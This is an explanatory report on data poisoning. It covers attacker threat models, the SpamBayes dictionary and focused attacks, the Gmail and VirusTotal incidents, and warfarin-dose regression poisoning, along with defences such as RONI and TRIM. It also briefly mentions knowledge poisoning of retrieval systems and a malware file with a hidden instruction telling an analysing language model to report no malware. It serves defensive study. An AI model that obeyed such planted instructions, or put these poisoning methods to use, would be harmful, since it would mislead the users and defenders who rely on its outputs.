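# Data poisoning: what an attacker can do by writing part of a model's training data

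## What data poisoning is and how to describe the attacker

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds false examples or alters existing ones so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems. Data poisoning matters because few organisations write all of their own training data. Most collect some of it from customers, sensors, household devices or the public web, and strangers can write to several of those sources.

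The first known data poisoning attack targeted Polygraph, a security program that derived signatures of computer worms from suspicious network traffic. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that fake suspicious traffic could keep Polygraph from producing accurate signatures, although its designers had built it to cope with random noise. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published to give the field a common vocabulary, identifies this attack as the first. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, also credits two other works from 2006 and divides the field somewhat differently from the NIST taxonomy.

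### How examples determine a model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small spam filter may have one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, while a large language model has billions. Training uses examples to find good values for the parameters. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the model should give. For instance, an email might be labeled "spam", or a patient's record might be labeled with the right dose. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on one example, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the total loss over the training set as low as it can.

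Every example adds one term to that total, and the algorithm treats all the terms alike. Suppose someone labels a thousand advertisements for pills "not spam". The parameters with the lowest total will now probably let such advertisements through, and the algorithm will find them. The software is working correctly, but it relies on the assumption that the training data resemble the inputs the model will meet in use, and that assumption is now false. Developers check the result by measuring test error, which is how often, or by how much, a trained model is wrong on honest data it has not seen. But a developer who sets aside part of a poisoned collection for testing will grade the model partly on the attacker's examples.

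In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. It chooses an action in each situation and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. A heating controller might earn reward for keeping a room near 20 degrees and lose some for every unit of fuel it burns. The training data are records of situations, actions and rewards, so an attacker who can raise the recorded reward for burning fuel at night can make night-time heating look like the better policy.

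### Where data poisoning begins and ends

In NIST's vocabulary, data poisoning means that the attacker controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies examples in it. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters or the updates that produce them. A supplier can do this by delivering a doctored model. A participant in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending updates instead of raw data to a server, can do it by sending doctored updates. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to a model that is already trained. For a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs, adding mislabelled photographs to the training set is data poisoning, while putting tape on a real stop sign so that the classifier misreads it is evasion.

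The word "poisoning" is now also used for attacks on language models that involve no training. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes "knowledge poisoning" of systems that look up documents before they answer. The attacker adds one document per target question to the collection that the system searches. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so deleting the added documents removes the attack. If a model has been trained on a poisoned record, the developer has to retrain or repair it, because deleting the record doesn't undo its effect on the parameters.

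Cinà and colleagues define data poisoning more broadly than NIST. They include the case in which a customer with little computing power hands the whole training job to an untrusted contractor, who then tampers with it. The NIST report, by Vassilev and colleagues, treats control over parameters or source code as a separate capability from control over training data. The narrower definition is useful in practice because a contractor who runs the entire training can do far more than a stranger who writes a few records, and using one name for both makes it easy to mistake a result about the contractor for a warning about the stranger.

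### Five questions about an attacker

Nobody can say whether a system is safe from "poisoning" in general. The answer depends on a threat model, a statement of the attacker against whom one judges the system. Five questions make up a usable one:

- Goal: what should the trained model do that it would not otherwise have done?
- Access: which parts of the data can the attacker write, and does the attacker also control inputs after training?
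- Budget: how much of the training data does the attacker control, as a share of the whole or as a number of items?
- Knowledge: what does the attacker know about the data, the model and the defences?
- Timing: does the victim train once, or retrain repeatedly on newly gathered data?

Published schemes classify attacks in other ways. Vassilev and colleagues classify them by learning method and stage, by goal, by capability and by knowledge. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses goals, label visibility, attacker knowledge and training paradigm. Neither scheme has a separate category for budget, though Cinà and colleagues include the share of poisoned data in the attacker's capability. Budget should be a separate question because much of the dispute about how realistic these attacks are concerns it.

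### Goals

An availability attack aims to raise a model's overall test error until the model is useless. Cinà and colleagues call this indiscriminate poisoning and illustrate it with the street-sign classifier, where the poison tilts the boundary between the two kinds of sign until the model misreads stop signs in general. Vassilev and colleagues note that the performance figures developers ordinarily monitor usually reveal such damage. An attacker can also make a system useless by slowing its predictions, as in the "sponge" attack that Cinà and colleagues mention.

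A targeted attack causes mistakes on only a few chosen inputs. For example, a classifier may read one particular stop sign as a speed limit sign but read every other sign correctly, so its overall test error barely changes. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks notoriously hard to defend against. The target can also be a group, such as all records that share certain features. For a language model, the chosen mistake may be a claim or a recommendation. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the attacker wants the future model to repeat specific narratives.

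A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues name BadNets, from 2017, as the first such attack. Its inventors added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as one target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoored model can perform normally on images without the patch, so the fault is hard to find for anyone who does not know the trigger.

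NIST groups these goals by the property of the system they damage. It classes availability attacks as availability breakdowns, and targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity violations, in which the system's outputs serve the attacker's purpose. A third group covers breaches of privacy, and a fourth, for generative systems, covers attacks that unlock forbidden uses. Cinà and colleagues add a distinction that NIST's classes do not spell out. An attack is error-generic if the attacker will accept any wrong answer, and error-specific if the attacker wants a particular one. The particular error can matter, since a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit is more dangerous than one that reads it as a billboard.

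The remaining goal, policy poisoning, applies to reinforcement learning. The attacker corrupts an agent's training data so that it learns a policy the attacker chose. NIST's index of attacks has no class for this, although the taxonomy says that data poisoning applies to every kind of learning. The closest fit is an integrity violation, but a target policy involves more than a few wrong labels. It specifies what the agent does in each situation, and each action helps determine which situation comes next.

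### Access and budget

An attacker may be able to insert new examples, modify existing ones, or only change labels. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can alter only labels, only inputs, or both. An attack that changes only labels is called label flipping. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies examples but does not choose their labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider this realistic and give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but its label comes from antivirus signatures or another outside method. Because of this restriction, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

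A backdoor attacker also needs some control over both the training data and the input they want misread, because the trigger has to appear in both. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires this. An attacker can easily put a patch on a road sign, but may not be able to insert a trigger into a hospital's blood-test results.

Access can also depend on chance. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* can post on the web like anyone else but cannot decide which pages a developer's crawler will collect. Only the text that reaches the training set counts towards the attacker's budget.

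If the attacker adds $n_p$ examples to $n_{tr}$ honest ones, the budget as a share is $n_p/(n_{tr}+n_p)$. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues call a share of up to 10 per cent small and one of up to 30 per cent medium. They are sceptical of attacks that need more. For example, some clean-label availability attacks on deep neural networks assume slight changes to nearly the whole training set, and they say it is no great surprise if poisoning works under those conditions. In 2022 they considered it still unclear whether availability attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practical settings.

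*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* defends large budgets, at least when the data come from machines. A plant or a city often buys its sensors from a few suppliers, so many devices share the same flaw, and an attacker who can break into one can break into the others with little extra effort. Both positions can be right about their own data. An attacker would have to corrupt a thousand volunteer photo labelers one by one, but might compromise a thousand identical sensors through the same flaw. A budget given as a percentage therefore means little unless we know how much effort each additional point takes.

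### Knowledge and timing

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole learning system: training data, model design and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters. Cinà and colleagues have no gray-box class and instead classify attacks with partial knowledge as black-box "transfer" attacks. In these, the attacker gathers similar data, trains a substitute model, designs the poison against the substitute and hopes it also works on the target model. The term "black-box" may therefore refer to quite different attackers in different papers.

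Researchers often assume that the attacker knows more than any outsider would. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who knows the model's parameters at every step of training. This assumption is useful for a defence, because a guarantee that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same access and budget. An attack that succeeds with full knowledge shows that a weakness exists, but leaves open whether an outsider could exploit it.

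An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access. The attacker in *TraceGuard* (2026) knows the model's exact architecture, the data sources and the filter meant to catch the poison, but can act only through the training data. An attacker can learn much of this information from what developers publish. Even the web poster with minimal knowledge can download publicly released filtering tools and test a text against them before posting it.

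Cinà and colleagues add to the description of the attacker what he or she knows about the inputs the model will face later, which earlier work had mostly left implicit. Several targeted attacks have high success rates because their designers tuned the poison to particular test images and then measured success on those same images. A camera on a road will never take exactly the same picture, because light and angle change, and Cinà and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the attack will still work.

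An attacker's options also depend on whether the model is retrained. With a single training run, the attacker has no model to query while preparing the poison and cannot correct a mistake afterwards. If a deployed model is retrained on data gathered since its last training, the attacker can observe the current version and adjust the next batch of poison. Vassilev and colleagues think poisoning is difficult in the real world because it requires control over part of the training process. But the incidents they list, including attacks on email spam filters and malware services, all happened after an initial release, and the attackers relied on continuous updating.

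### The attacker's problem in symbols

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes data poisoning as a game. The victim generates clean data, the attacker flips some of the labels, and the victim fits a model to the result. The attacker wins if the model gives a chosen input the label the attacker wanted. Because the attacker acts before training, planning well requires predicting the model that each possible poison would produce. The attacker's optimisation problem therefore contains the victim's.

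Let $D$ be the clean data, $P$ the poison and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The victim's problem is the inner one:

$$\theta^{*}(P)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(D\cup P,\ \theta)$$

In words: the victim picks the parameters with the lowest training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean data and the poison together. The attacker's problem is the outer one:

$$\max_{P\in\Delta}\ A\big(\theta^{*}(P)\big)$$

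The attacker's access and budget determine $\Delta$, the set of poisons they can use. From this set, the attacker picks the poison $P$ whose resulting model scores highest on the attacker's objective $A$. An attacker who modifies records instead of adding them faces the same problem, with the altered dataset in place of $D\cup P$.

The attacker's goal determines $A$. For an availability attack, $A$ is the model's loss on honest data outside the training set, so the attacker maximizes the same kind of quantity that the victim minimizes. For a targeted attack, $A$ is high when the model has low loss both on honest data, which keeps the attack hidden, and on the chosen inputs with the attacker's labels. A backdoor attack has the same form, with the trigger added to the chosen inputs. Cinà and colleagues write all three as one formula with two weights. The two-level structure also describes an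 attacker who alters the rewards in an agent's training log.

An attacker must know both the clean data and the training method to compute $\theta^{*}$, the solution to the inner problem. An attacker who lacks either has to estimate $\theta^{*}$ using a substitute for what is missing.

Even with full knowledge, the calculation takes a lot of computing, because every change to the poison changes the model that training would produce. The standard approach follows the slope of $A$ with respect to the poison, and to find that slope the attacker must invert a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. A model with a million parameters gives a matrix of a trillion entries, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies the computing time by eight. Researchers have therefore developed shortcuts such as feature collision, which slightly alters a training image until the network's internal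 representation of it matches that of the target. This works if the victim trains only the final layer, leaving that representation fixed, but fails if the victim trains the whole network. An attacker can also skip the optimisation and flip labels or paste in a patch, which takes little computing but may require more poison and be easier to spot.

### One false temperature reading

A model with a single parameter shows the parts at work. A building manager wants one number for the usual temperature of a room and has 100 readings. Ninety-nine are honest and say 20 degrees. The attacker controls the last one, a budget of 1 per cent. If the loss is the squared distance between the number and each reading, the number with the lowest total loss is the mean, so a false reading $r$ gives

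$$\theta^{*}(r)=\frac{99\times 20+r}{100}=19.8+\frac{r}{100}$$

A false reading of 1,000 moves the mean to 29.8 degrees. A larger false reading would move it further, so if any number is allowed, the attacker has no best value to choose.

Now the manager installs a range check that rejects everything above 50. The most damaging reading the attacker can send is then exactly 50, which brings the mean to 20.3. With the same budget, the damage falls from 9.8 degrees to 0.3. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* uses limits of this kind in its threat model, where the bounds on a replaced data point can come from what is physically measurable or from clipping the data beforehand. The check still lets some poison through, but the attacker now needs 33 false readings out of the 100 to do the earlier damage. An attacker who doesn't know about the check and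 sends 1,000 has no effect, because the reading is rejected.

The manager could also change the loss from the squared distance to the plain distance. The best number is then the median, the middle reading when all are in order. Up to 49 false readings leave the median at 20, whatever their size. An attacker who had planned for a mean would use all 33 false readings without moving the result.

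## A spam filter retrained on the mail it receives

A spam filter that learns from incoming mail takes some of its training data from spammers, because anyone who knows an address can write to it. Almost any word can appear in an honest message, so the filter's operator can't rule out messages by their words alone, the way the building manager could reject a room temperature of 1,000 degrees.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested what an attacker could do to SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They chose it partly because it decides by machine learning alone. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use the same statistical method, although SpamAssassin combines the result with other checks. In the scenario they studied, an organisation trains one filter on all its users' mail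 and retrains it at intervals, such as every week. The attacker sends email and waits for the next retraining, without breaking into anything.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and counts how many spam and how many legitimate messages contain each one. Let $N_S$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set (the H stands for "ham", the usual nickname for legitimate mail). Let $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ be the numbers that contain the word $w$. The raw spam score of the word is

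$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

A word's score is the share of spam that contains it, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. A word found only in spam scores 1, one found only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one equally common in both scores 0.5.

A score that rests on one or two messages is unreliable, so SpamBayes pulls it towards a default value $x$:

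$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ sets how much weight the default gets. A word seen in hundreds of messages practically keeps its raw score.

To classify a new message, the filter takes at most 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then pools them with Fisher's method, a statistical technique for combining independent tests, into one message score:

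$$I=\frac{1+H-S}{2}$$

$H$ is close to 1 when the words taken together look like spam, and $S$ is close to 1 when they look legitimate. By default, the filter accepts messages that score 0.15 or less, labels those above 0.9 as spam, and labels the rest "unsure". Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" label on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a "spam" label, since a user who has to go through many unsure messages saves little time.

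### Honest labels on dishonest text

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can write any text in the body of an email but cannot freely choose the headers, and that every attack message enters the training set as spam. That label is correct, because the message is unsolicited junk. A careful employee who sorts the training mail by hand will mark it as spam, and an organisation that retrains on everything it receives will train on it too. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write a message that the current filter gets wrong. Nelson and colleagues thought this might be possible but did not test it.

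The attack works because the filter learns about individual words, while the person who labels the mail judges the whole message. If a junk email contains the words "invoice", "Thursday" and "regards", the filter adds one to each word's spam count.

Take a training set of 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages. Add 20 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the total, each with the same long list of ordinary words. The set now holds 1,020 spam messages. A word that had appeared in one legitimate message and no spam now appears in 20 spam messages, so its raw score rises from 0 to

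$$\frac{20/1020}{20/1020+1/1000}\approx 0.95$$

A common word that had appeared in 100 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages now appears in 22 spam messages. Its raw score rises only from 0.02 to 0.18, because its 100 appearances in legitimate messages outnumber the 20 the attacker added. The table also gives the smoothed scores for the illustrative values $x=0.5$ and $s=1$.

| Word before the attack | Raw score before | Raw score after | Smoothed score before | Smoothed score after |
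|---|---|---|---|---|
| In no message at all | none | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| In 1 legitimate message, no spam | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| In 100 legitimate messages, 2 spam | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Smoothing gives little protection because 20 copies are enough to outweigh the default score of 0.5. The attack also works with words the filter had not seen before. The filter used to ignore these words because 0.5 lies inside the band of scores it skips. After the attack, those on the attacker's list count as strong evidence of spam.

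Suppose a legitimate message has one common and three rare scored words, with the smoothed scores in the table. Fisher's method gives the message a score of 0.03 before the attack and 0.92 after, so it moves from the inbox to the spam folder. A message with one common and one rare word goes from 0.04 to 0.62, which counts as "unsure". Real messages have many more scored words, including some from the header, so the result depends on the mix of common and rare words. But legitimate mail contains plenty of rare words, such as surnames, street names and project names.

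### Making the filter unusable

The best strategy for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail is to include every possible word in the attack message. Adding a word doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it, so an extra word can only help the attacker. Nelson and colleagues used a dictionary to approximate the set of all possible words.

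They tried two word lists. One was the 98,568-word English dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker, and the other was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups. They also simulated the ideal attack, which covers every possible word. The mail came from a public research collection of 92,189 messages, which combined the energy company Enron's email archive with added spam. In the main experiment, they trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and measured its errors on messages they had held back.

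With 101 attack messages, 1 per cent of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The Aspell list did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings that people use in email. The attack had only a marginal effect on how the filter classified spam. Nelson and colleagues conclude that most users would gain nothing from such a filter and would switch it off, letting all the spam through. They did not observe any users, but few people would probably keep a filter that mishandles a third of their real mail.

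Nelson and colleagues qualify the figure of 1 per cent by also counting tokens. At 204 attack messages, or 2 per cent, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together, so the attacker wrote most of the text in the training set. These figures imply that an ordinary message had about 290 tokens on average and an attack message more than 300 times as many.

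With a limit on message length, this version of the attack would require many more messages. At 290 words per message, repeating each of the 90,000 words 101 times would take about 31,000 messages, three times the number in the original training set. The attacker could respond with a shorter list of words that are especially useful against this victim. Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adapt to checks on size or word distribution, and decided not to pursue that arms race.

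### Blocking one expected message

The focused attack is meant to stop a particular email from reaching its recipient. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep competing bids from a client. The contractor sends the client spam containing the names of competitors, their products and their employees. Bids may also follow a common template, which makes their wording easier to guess. After the next retraining, the filter is more likely to classify a bid containing those names as spam. Nelson and colleagues class this as an availability attack, as they do every attack that blocks legitimate mail, but its goal makes it a targeted attack.

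The experiment used 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets and a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. The attacker guessed each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability and put the correctly guessed words into 300 attack messages. (The paper gives this as 16 per cent of the original training mail, but 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000.) When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the words correctly, the classification changed for 60 per cent of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90 per cent of the time.

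The attacker needs to guess only some of the target's words, because the attack sharply raises the scores of the guessed words and only slightly lowers the scores of the others. Those scores fall because the attack adds spam messages in which the words don't appear. The attack needs many messages, however. With 100 messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target only 32 per cent of the time.

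In this setting, the focused attacker sent more messages than the dictionary attacker, but the messages could be short. The filter kept working for other mail, so the victim would have no obvious reason to investigate. However, the attacker has to know roughly what the target email will contain and get the attack messages into the training set before it arrives.

### Rejecting mail that makes the filter worse

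Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), in which the defender checks how a message would affect the filter's accuracy before training on it. The defender randomly draws 20 messages from the existing mail for training and another 50 for validation. They train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the 20 plus the new message, then compare the two filters' errors on the 50. They run this trial five times with fresh samples and reject the message if it causes a large average increase in errors.

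The test is sensitive because the training set is small. One message among 21 makes up nearly 5 per cent of the data, whereas one among 10,000 would barely change the filter. Every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter correctly accepted by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

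Nelson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They tested 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, all with very long word lists. An attacker who knew about the test could presumably send more messages with shorter lists, each doing less damage. The defender also needs a pool of mail that is mostly clean, because otherwise the validation set would contain the attacker's messages too.

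RONI fails against the focused attack. The attack messages are designed to get one future email blocked, and the 50 emails in the validation set may include nothing like it. RONI then measures no more damage from the attack messages than from ordinary spam. A client who expected sabotage of a tender could add sample bids to the validation set, but this requires knowing in advance which mail an attacker wants to block.

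Another possible defence is to adjust the filter's thresholds. The dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so different cut-offs might still separate them. The defender trains a filter on half the data, scores the other half and sets the thresholds from the results. In tests, this stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it put almost all spam in the "unsure" category, even with an attack of only 1 per cent.

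SpamBayes users heard about the work within weeks. Mason (2008), in the mailing-list thread *interesting paper*, suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008), replying in the same thread, thought he was already doing something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. That may well be true for dictionary attacks, since most people would hesitate to train a filter on a 90,000-word email, but a focused attack message would look like any other spam.

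### The campaigns against Gmail

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over training, but they list three documented exceptions: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Their reason does not fit systems like these very well, because a service that trains on what strangers submit gives them some control over its training. With SpamBayes, an attacker could get that control by sending email. The first-hand accounts are less definite than the NIST summary about whether real attackers have achieved much with it.

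According to that summary, attackers made several large-scale efforts to poison Gmail's classifier at about the time of the Tay incident in 2016, sending millions of emails so that other malicious emails would pass undetected. Vassilev and colleagues take this from a web page by the security company Nisos. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account from inside Google, gives a different date and method. Bursztein says some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The two sources may describe different campaigns, or the NIST version may be an imprecise account of the same practice.

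Bursztein's post is good evidence that the attempts happened. It does not give the number of false reports or claim that any attempt succeeded.

The Gmail attackers, unlike the SpamBayes attacker, could label messages by pressing "not spam". They also had the opposite goal of getting spam into inboxes. Nelson and colleagues expected that training a filter on attack messages labelled as legitimate would make this possible.

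The SpamBayes formula gives an idea of how many messages an attacker needs, although Gmail's filter works differently. Suppose a word appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 1 of 1,000 legitimate ones, giving it a raw score of 0.995. Adding 20 messages that contain the word and are labelled legitimate lowers the score only to 0.91. Adding about 200 brings it near 0.5. For a word the filter has never seen, such as a newly registered web address, 20 false reports are enough. Spammers who want the filter to accept their usual words therefore need to report many messages as legitimate, which would be consistent with the mass reporting that Bursztein describes.

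Gmail is also a harder target than SpamBayes because it combines several systems, including a record of senders' reputations, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier. Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses account for a large fraction of the training data. A service can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give less weight to each further report from the same person. An attacker can get round a cap by using more accounts, which Bursztein notes that black markets routinely sell, but each account adds to the attacker's costs.

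His other recommendations apply to the retrained model as a whole. The service can run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their decisions. It can also keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content, and release a new classifier only if it classifies this set correctly. Like RONI, a golden dataset can miss damage that affects only kinds of messages nobody thought to include. Comparing the two classifiers should catch a sudden shift, but may miss one spread over many retrainings, as in the slow poisoning of anomaly detectors.

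Bursztein also describes people who use feedback to get legitimate content penalised, which he counts as data poisoning. The focused attack has the same motive. In 2017 a group of users of the 4chan message board left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. He also shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. The CNN example is weaker evidence than the Gmail campaigns, because a store can rank apps by their average rating without training a model on the ratings.

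### The altered ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal lets anyone upload a suspicious file and shares the file and the verdicts of many antivirus products with the security industry. Christiaan Beek of the security company McAfee reported an incident on the service, according to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early text of the case in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE. Investigators noticed an unusual rise in one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was between 74 and 98 per cent similar. The person had used a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce mutant variants from one original file.

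Several antivirus vendors began to classify the variants as members of the family, although most of the variants would not run. The uploader supplied only the files, and the vendors attached the labels. This resembles the SpamBayes attack, except that the labels here are open to dispute, because a broken copy of ransomware has the family's code but can't lock anybody's files.

The case text asserts that the mutants poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to identify the family, but it does not report any classifier's accuracy before and after, identify the uploader, or establish a motive. Vassilev and colleagues go further and write that the samples were submitted to cause misclassification of the family. But a malware author might also upload variants to see which ones antivirus products fail to detect. That would be an attempt at evasion, with the effect on training data as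 a by-product. The entry in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, classes the incident as "ingest poisoning" but credits the same McAfee team, so it is not independent confirmation.

Newer cases that sound similar are different attacks. The current catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, includes a malware sample uploaded to VirusTotal in 2025. It contained a hidden instruction telling any language model that analysed the file to report no malware. This attack targeted a model already in use, and it failed against the models that the security company Check Point tested. Three other entries have "poisoned" in their titles, but they concern a malicious add-on for an AI assistant, a software package that secretly copied its users' emails to the attacker, and a tool whose description contained instructions that made an AI agent leak login credentials. None of 13 consecutive entries that MITRE created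 between December 2025 and March 2026 describes poisoned training data. But the number of public cases is a poor guide to the number of attempts, because a company that finds false reports in its training data has little reason to announce it, and Bursztein described the attempts against Gmail as a regular occurrence.

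## A drug-dosing model trained on false patient records

The worst an attacker can do to a message in a spam filter is get it put in the wrong class, whereas a regression model predicts a number, which can be wrong by a little or a lot. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, measured how far false training records can shift such predictions. One of their test cases was the weekly dose of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Warfarin has a narrow therapeutic window, meaning the gap between too little and too much is small.

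The imagined setting is medicine that adjusts treatment in real time using data crowdsourced from many patients. An attacker who controlled a few of the patients' devices could submit invented measurements. The study examined an availability attack.

### Fitting doses by least squares

The researchers used a public dataset of 5,700 warfarin patients. Each record gives a patient's demographic details, reason for taking the drug, variants of two relevant genes, other medication and actual dose. After conversion into numbers, a record has 167 inputs, or features. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With $x_i$ for the features of patient $i$, $y_i$ for the dose, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for the constant, training solves

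$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w^{\top}x_i+b-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The sum is the mean squared error over the $n$ records, hence the name least squares. The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The two most popular versions are ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, and LASSO, which penalises their absolute values.

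Because the errors are squared, extreme records have a large effect on the model. An error of 40 milligrams adds 16 times as much to the total as an error of 10, so training favors a model with many small errors over one with a few large ones.

For example, suppose the dose depends on a single gene variant. Of 80 real patients, 40 carry the variant and need 20 mg a week, and the other 40 need 40 mg. With one yes-or-no feature and no penalty, least squares predicts the average dose of each group, so both predictions are correct. An attacker then adds 20 invented carriers who take 80 mg a week. The average for carriers becomes $(40\times 20+20\times 80)/60=40$. A fifth of the records are now false, and the model recommends twice the right dose for every carrier.

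### Moving the false records

With 167 features, an attacker can't work out the best false records by hand. Jagielski and colleagues started with copies of randomly chosen real records and moved each dose to the opposite end of the permitted range, so that a patient on a low dose now had the maximum. Then, one record at a time, they calculated which small change would most increase the model's error, moved the record in that direction and retrained the model. They repeated the cycle until the error stopped rising noticeably.

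This is the two-level problem from the start of the report, and here an attacker can solve the inner part with little computation. For the warfarin model, the matrix to invert has only 168 rows. Even on a dataset of house prices with 275 features, the whole attack took less than seven minutes.

Earlier attacks on classifiers had kept the label of each false example fixed and changed only its features. In regression the dose is a number too, so the attacker can also adjust it step by step. For plain least squares, the slope of the attacker's objective $W$ with respect to a false dose $y_c$ is

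$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial y_c}=\frac{2}{n}\big(f(x_c,\theta)-f(x_c,\theta')\big)$$

Here $f(x_c,\theta)$ is the poisoned model's prediction for the invented patient, and $f(x_c,\theta')$ is the clean model's prediction. If the poison has already pushed the prediction up, the slope is positive, so the attacker should raise the false dose further. The dose keeps moving away from the clean model's prediction until it reaches the edge of the permitted range. Most of the effective false records ended up near the corners of the range.

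A quicker attack uses this observation and takes a fraction of a second. The attacker draws invented patients from a distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real data, then rounds their features to the extremes. For each patient, the attacker gets the model's predicted dose and records the opposite extreme from the prediction as the dose. This attack was usually less effective than the step-by-step attack, but did about as well against ridge regression on the warfarin data.

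The attacker doesn't need the victim's records either. Poison that Jagielski and colleagues designed on a substitute set of warfarin patients did slightly more damage than poison designed on the real training set. The attacker in these tests still knew the features and the learning algorithm.

### The change in predicted doses

In the most severe test, a fifth of the training records were false. The researchers used 1,400 records from each dataset and trained on a third of them, so the attacker would have added about 117 false records to 467 genuine ones. The table gives the change in the predicted warfarin dose.

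| Share of patients | Change with LASSO | Change with ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | at least 37% | at least 32% |
| 75 per cent | at least 93% | at least 88% |
| 50 per cent | at least 139% | at least 151% |
| 25 per cent | at least 224% | at least 274% |
| 10 per cent | at least 359% | at least 460% |

The paper's text calls some of these figures averages, but its table lists quantiles. A dose can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so half of the patients would have received more than double. With 8 per cent false records (about 41, by the same arithmetic), the dose still changed by at least 75 per cent for half of the patients.

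These doses are predictions, not prescriptions. The median patient in the data took 30 mg a week, so a doctor would probably question a recommendation of 72 mg. An attacker who wanted to hurt patients without anyone noticing would have to make smaller changes.

### Training on the records that fit best

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, which they called TRIM. It assumes that $p$ of the $N$ records are false and looks for the $n=N-p$ records that a linear model can fit best. The defender

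- fits a model to a random selection of $n$ records;
- calculates the error of this model on all $N$ records;
- keeps the $n$ records with the smallest errors and fits a new model to them;
- repeats the last two steps until the loss stops falling.

In the gene variant example, the first model predicts about 40 mg for carriers. This is 20 mg away from the doses in the real carriers' records and 40 mg away from those in the invented records. TRIM drops the 20 records with the largest errors, which are exactly the invented ones, and the next model it fits predicts 20 mg for carriers again.

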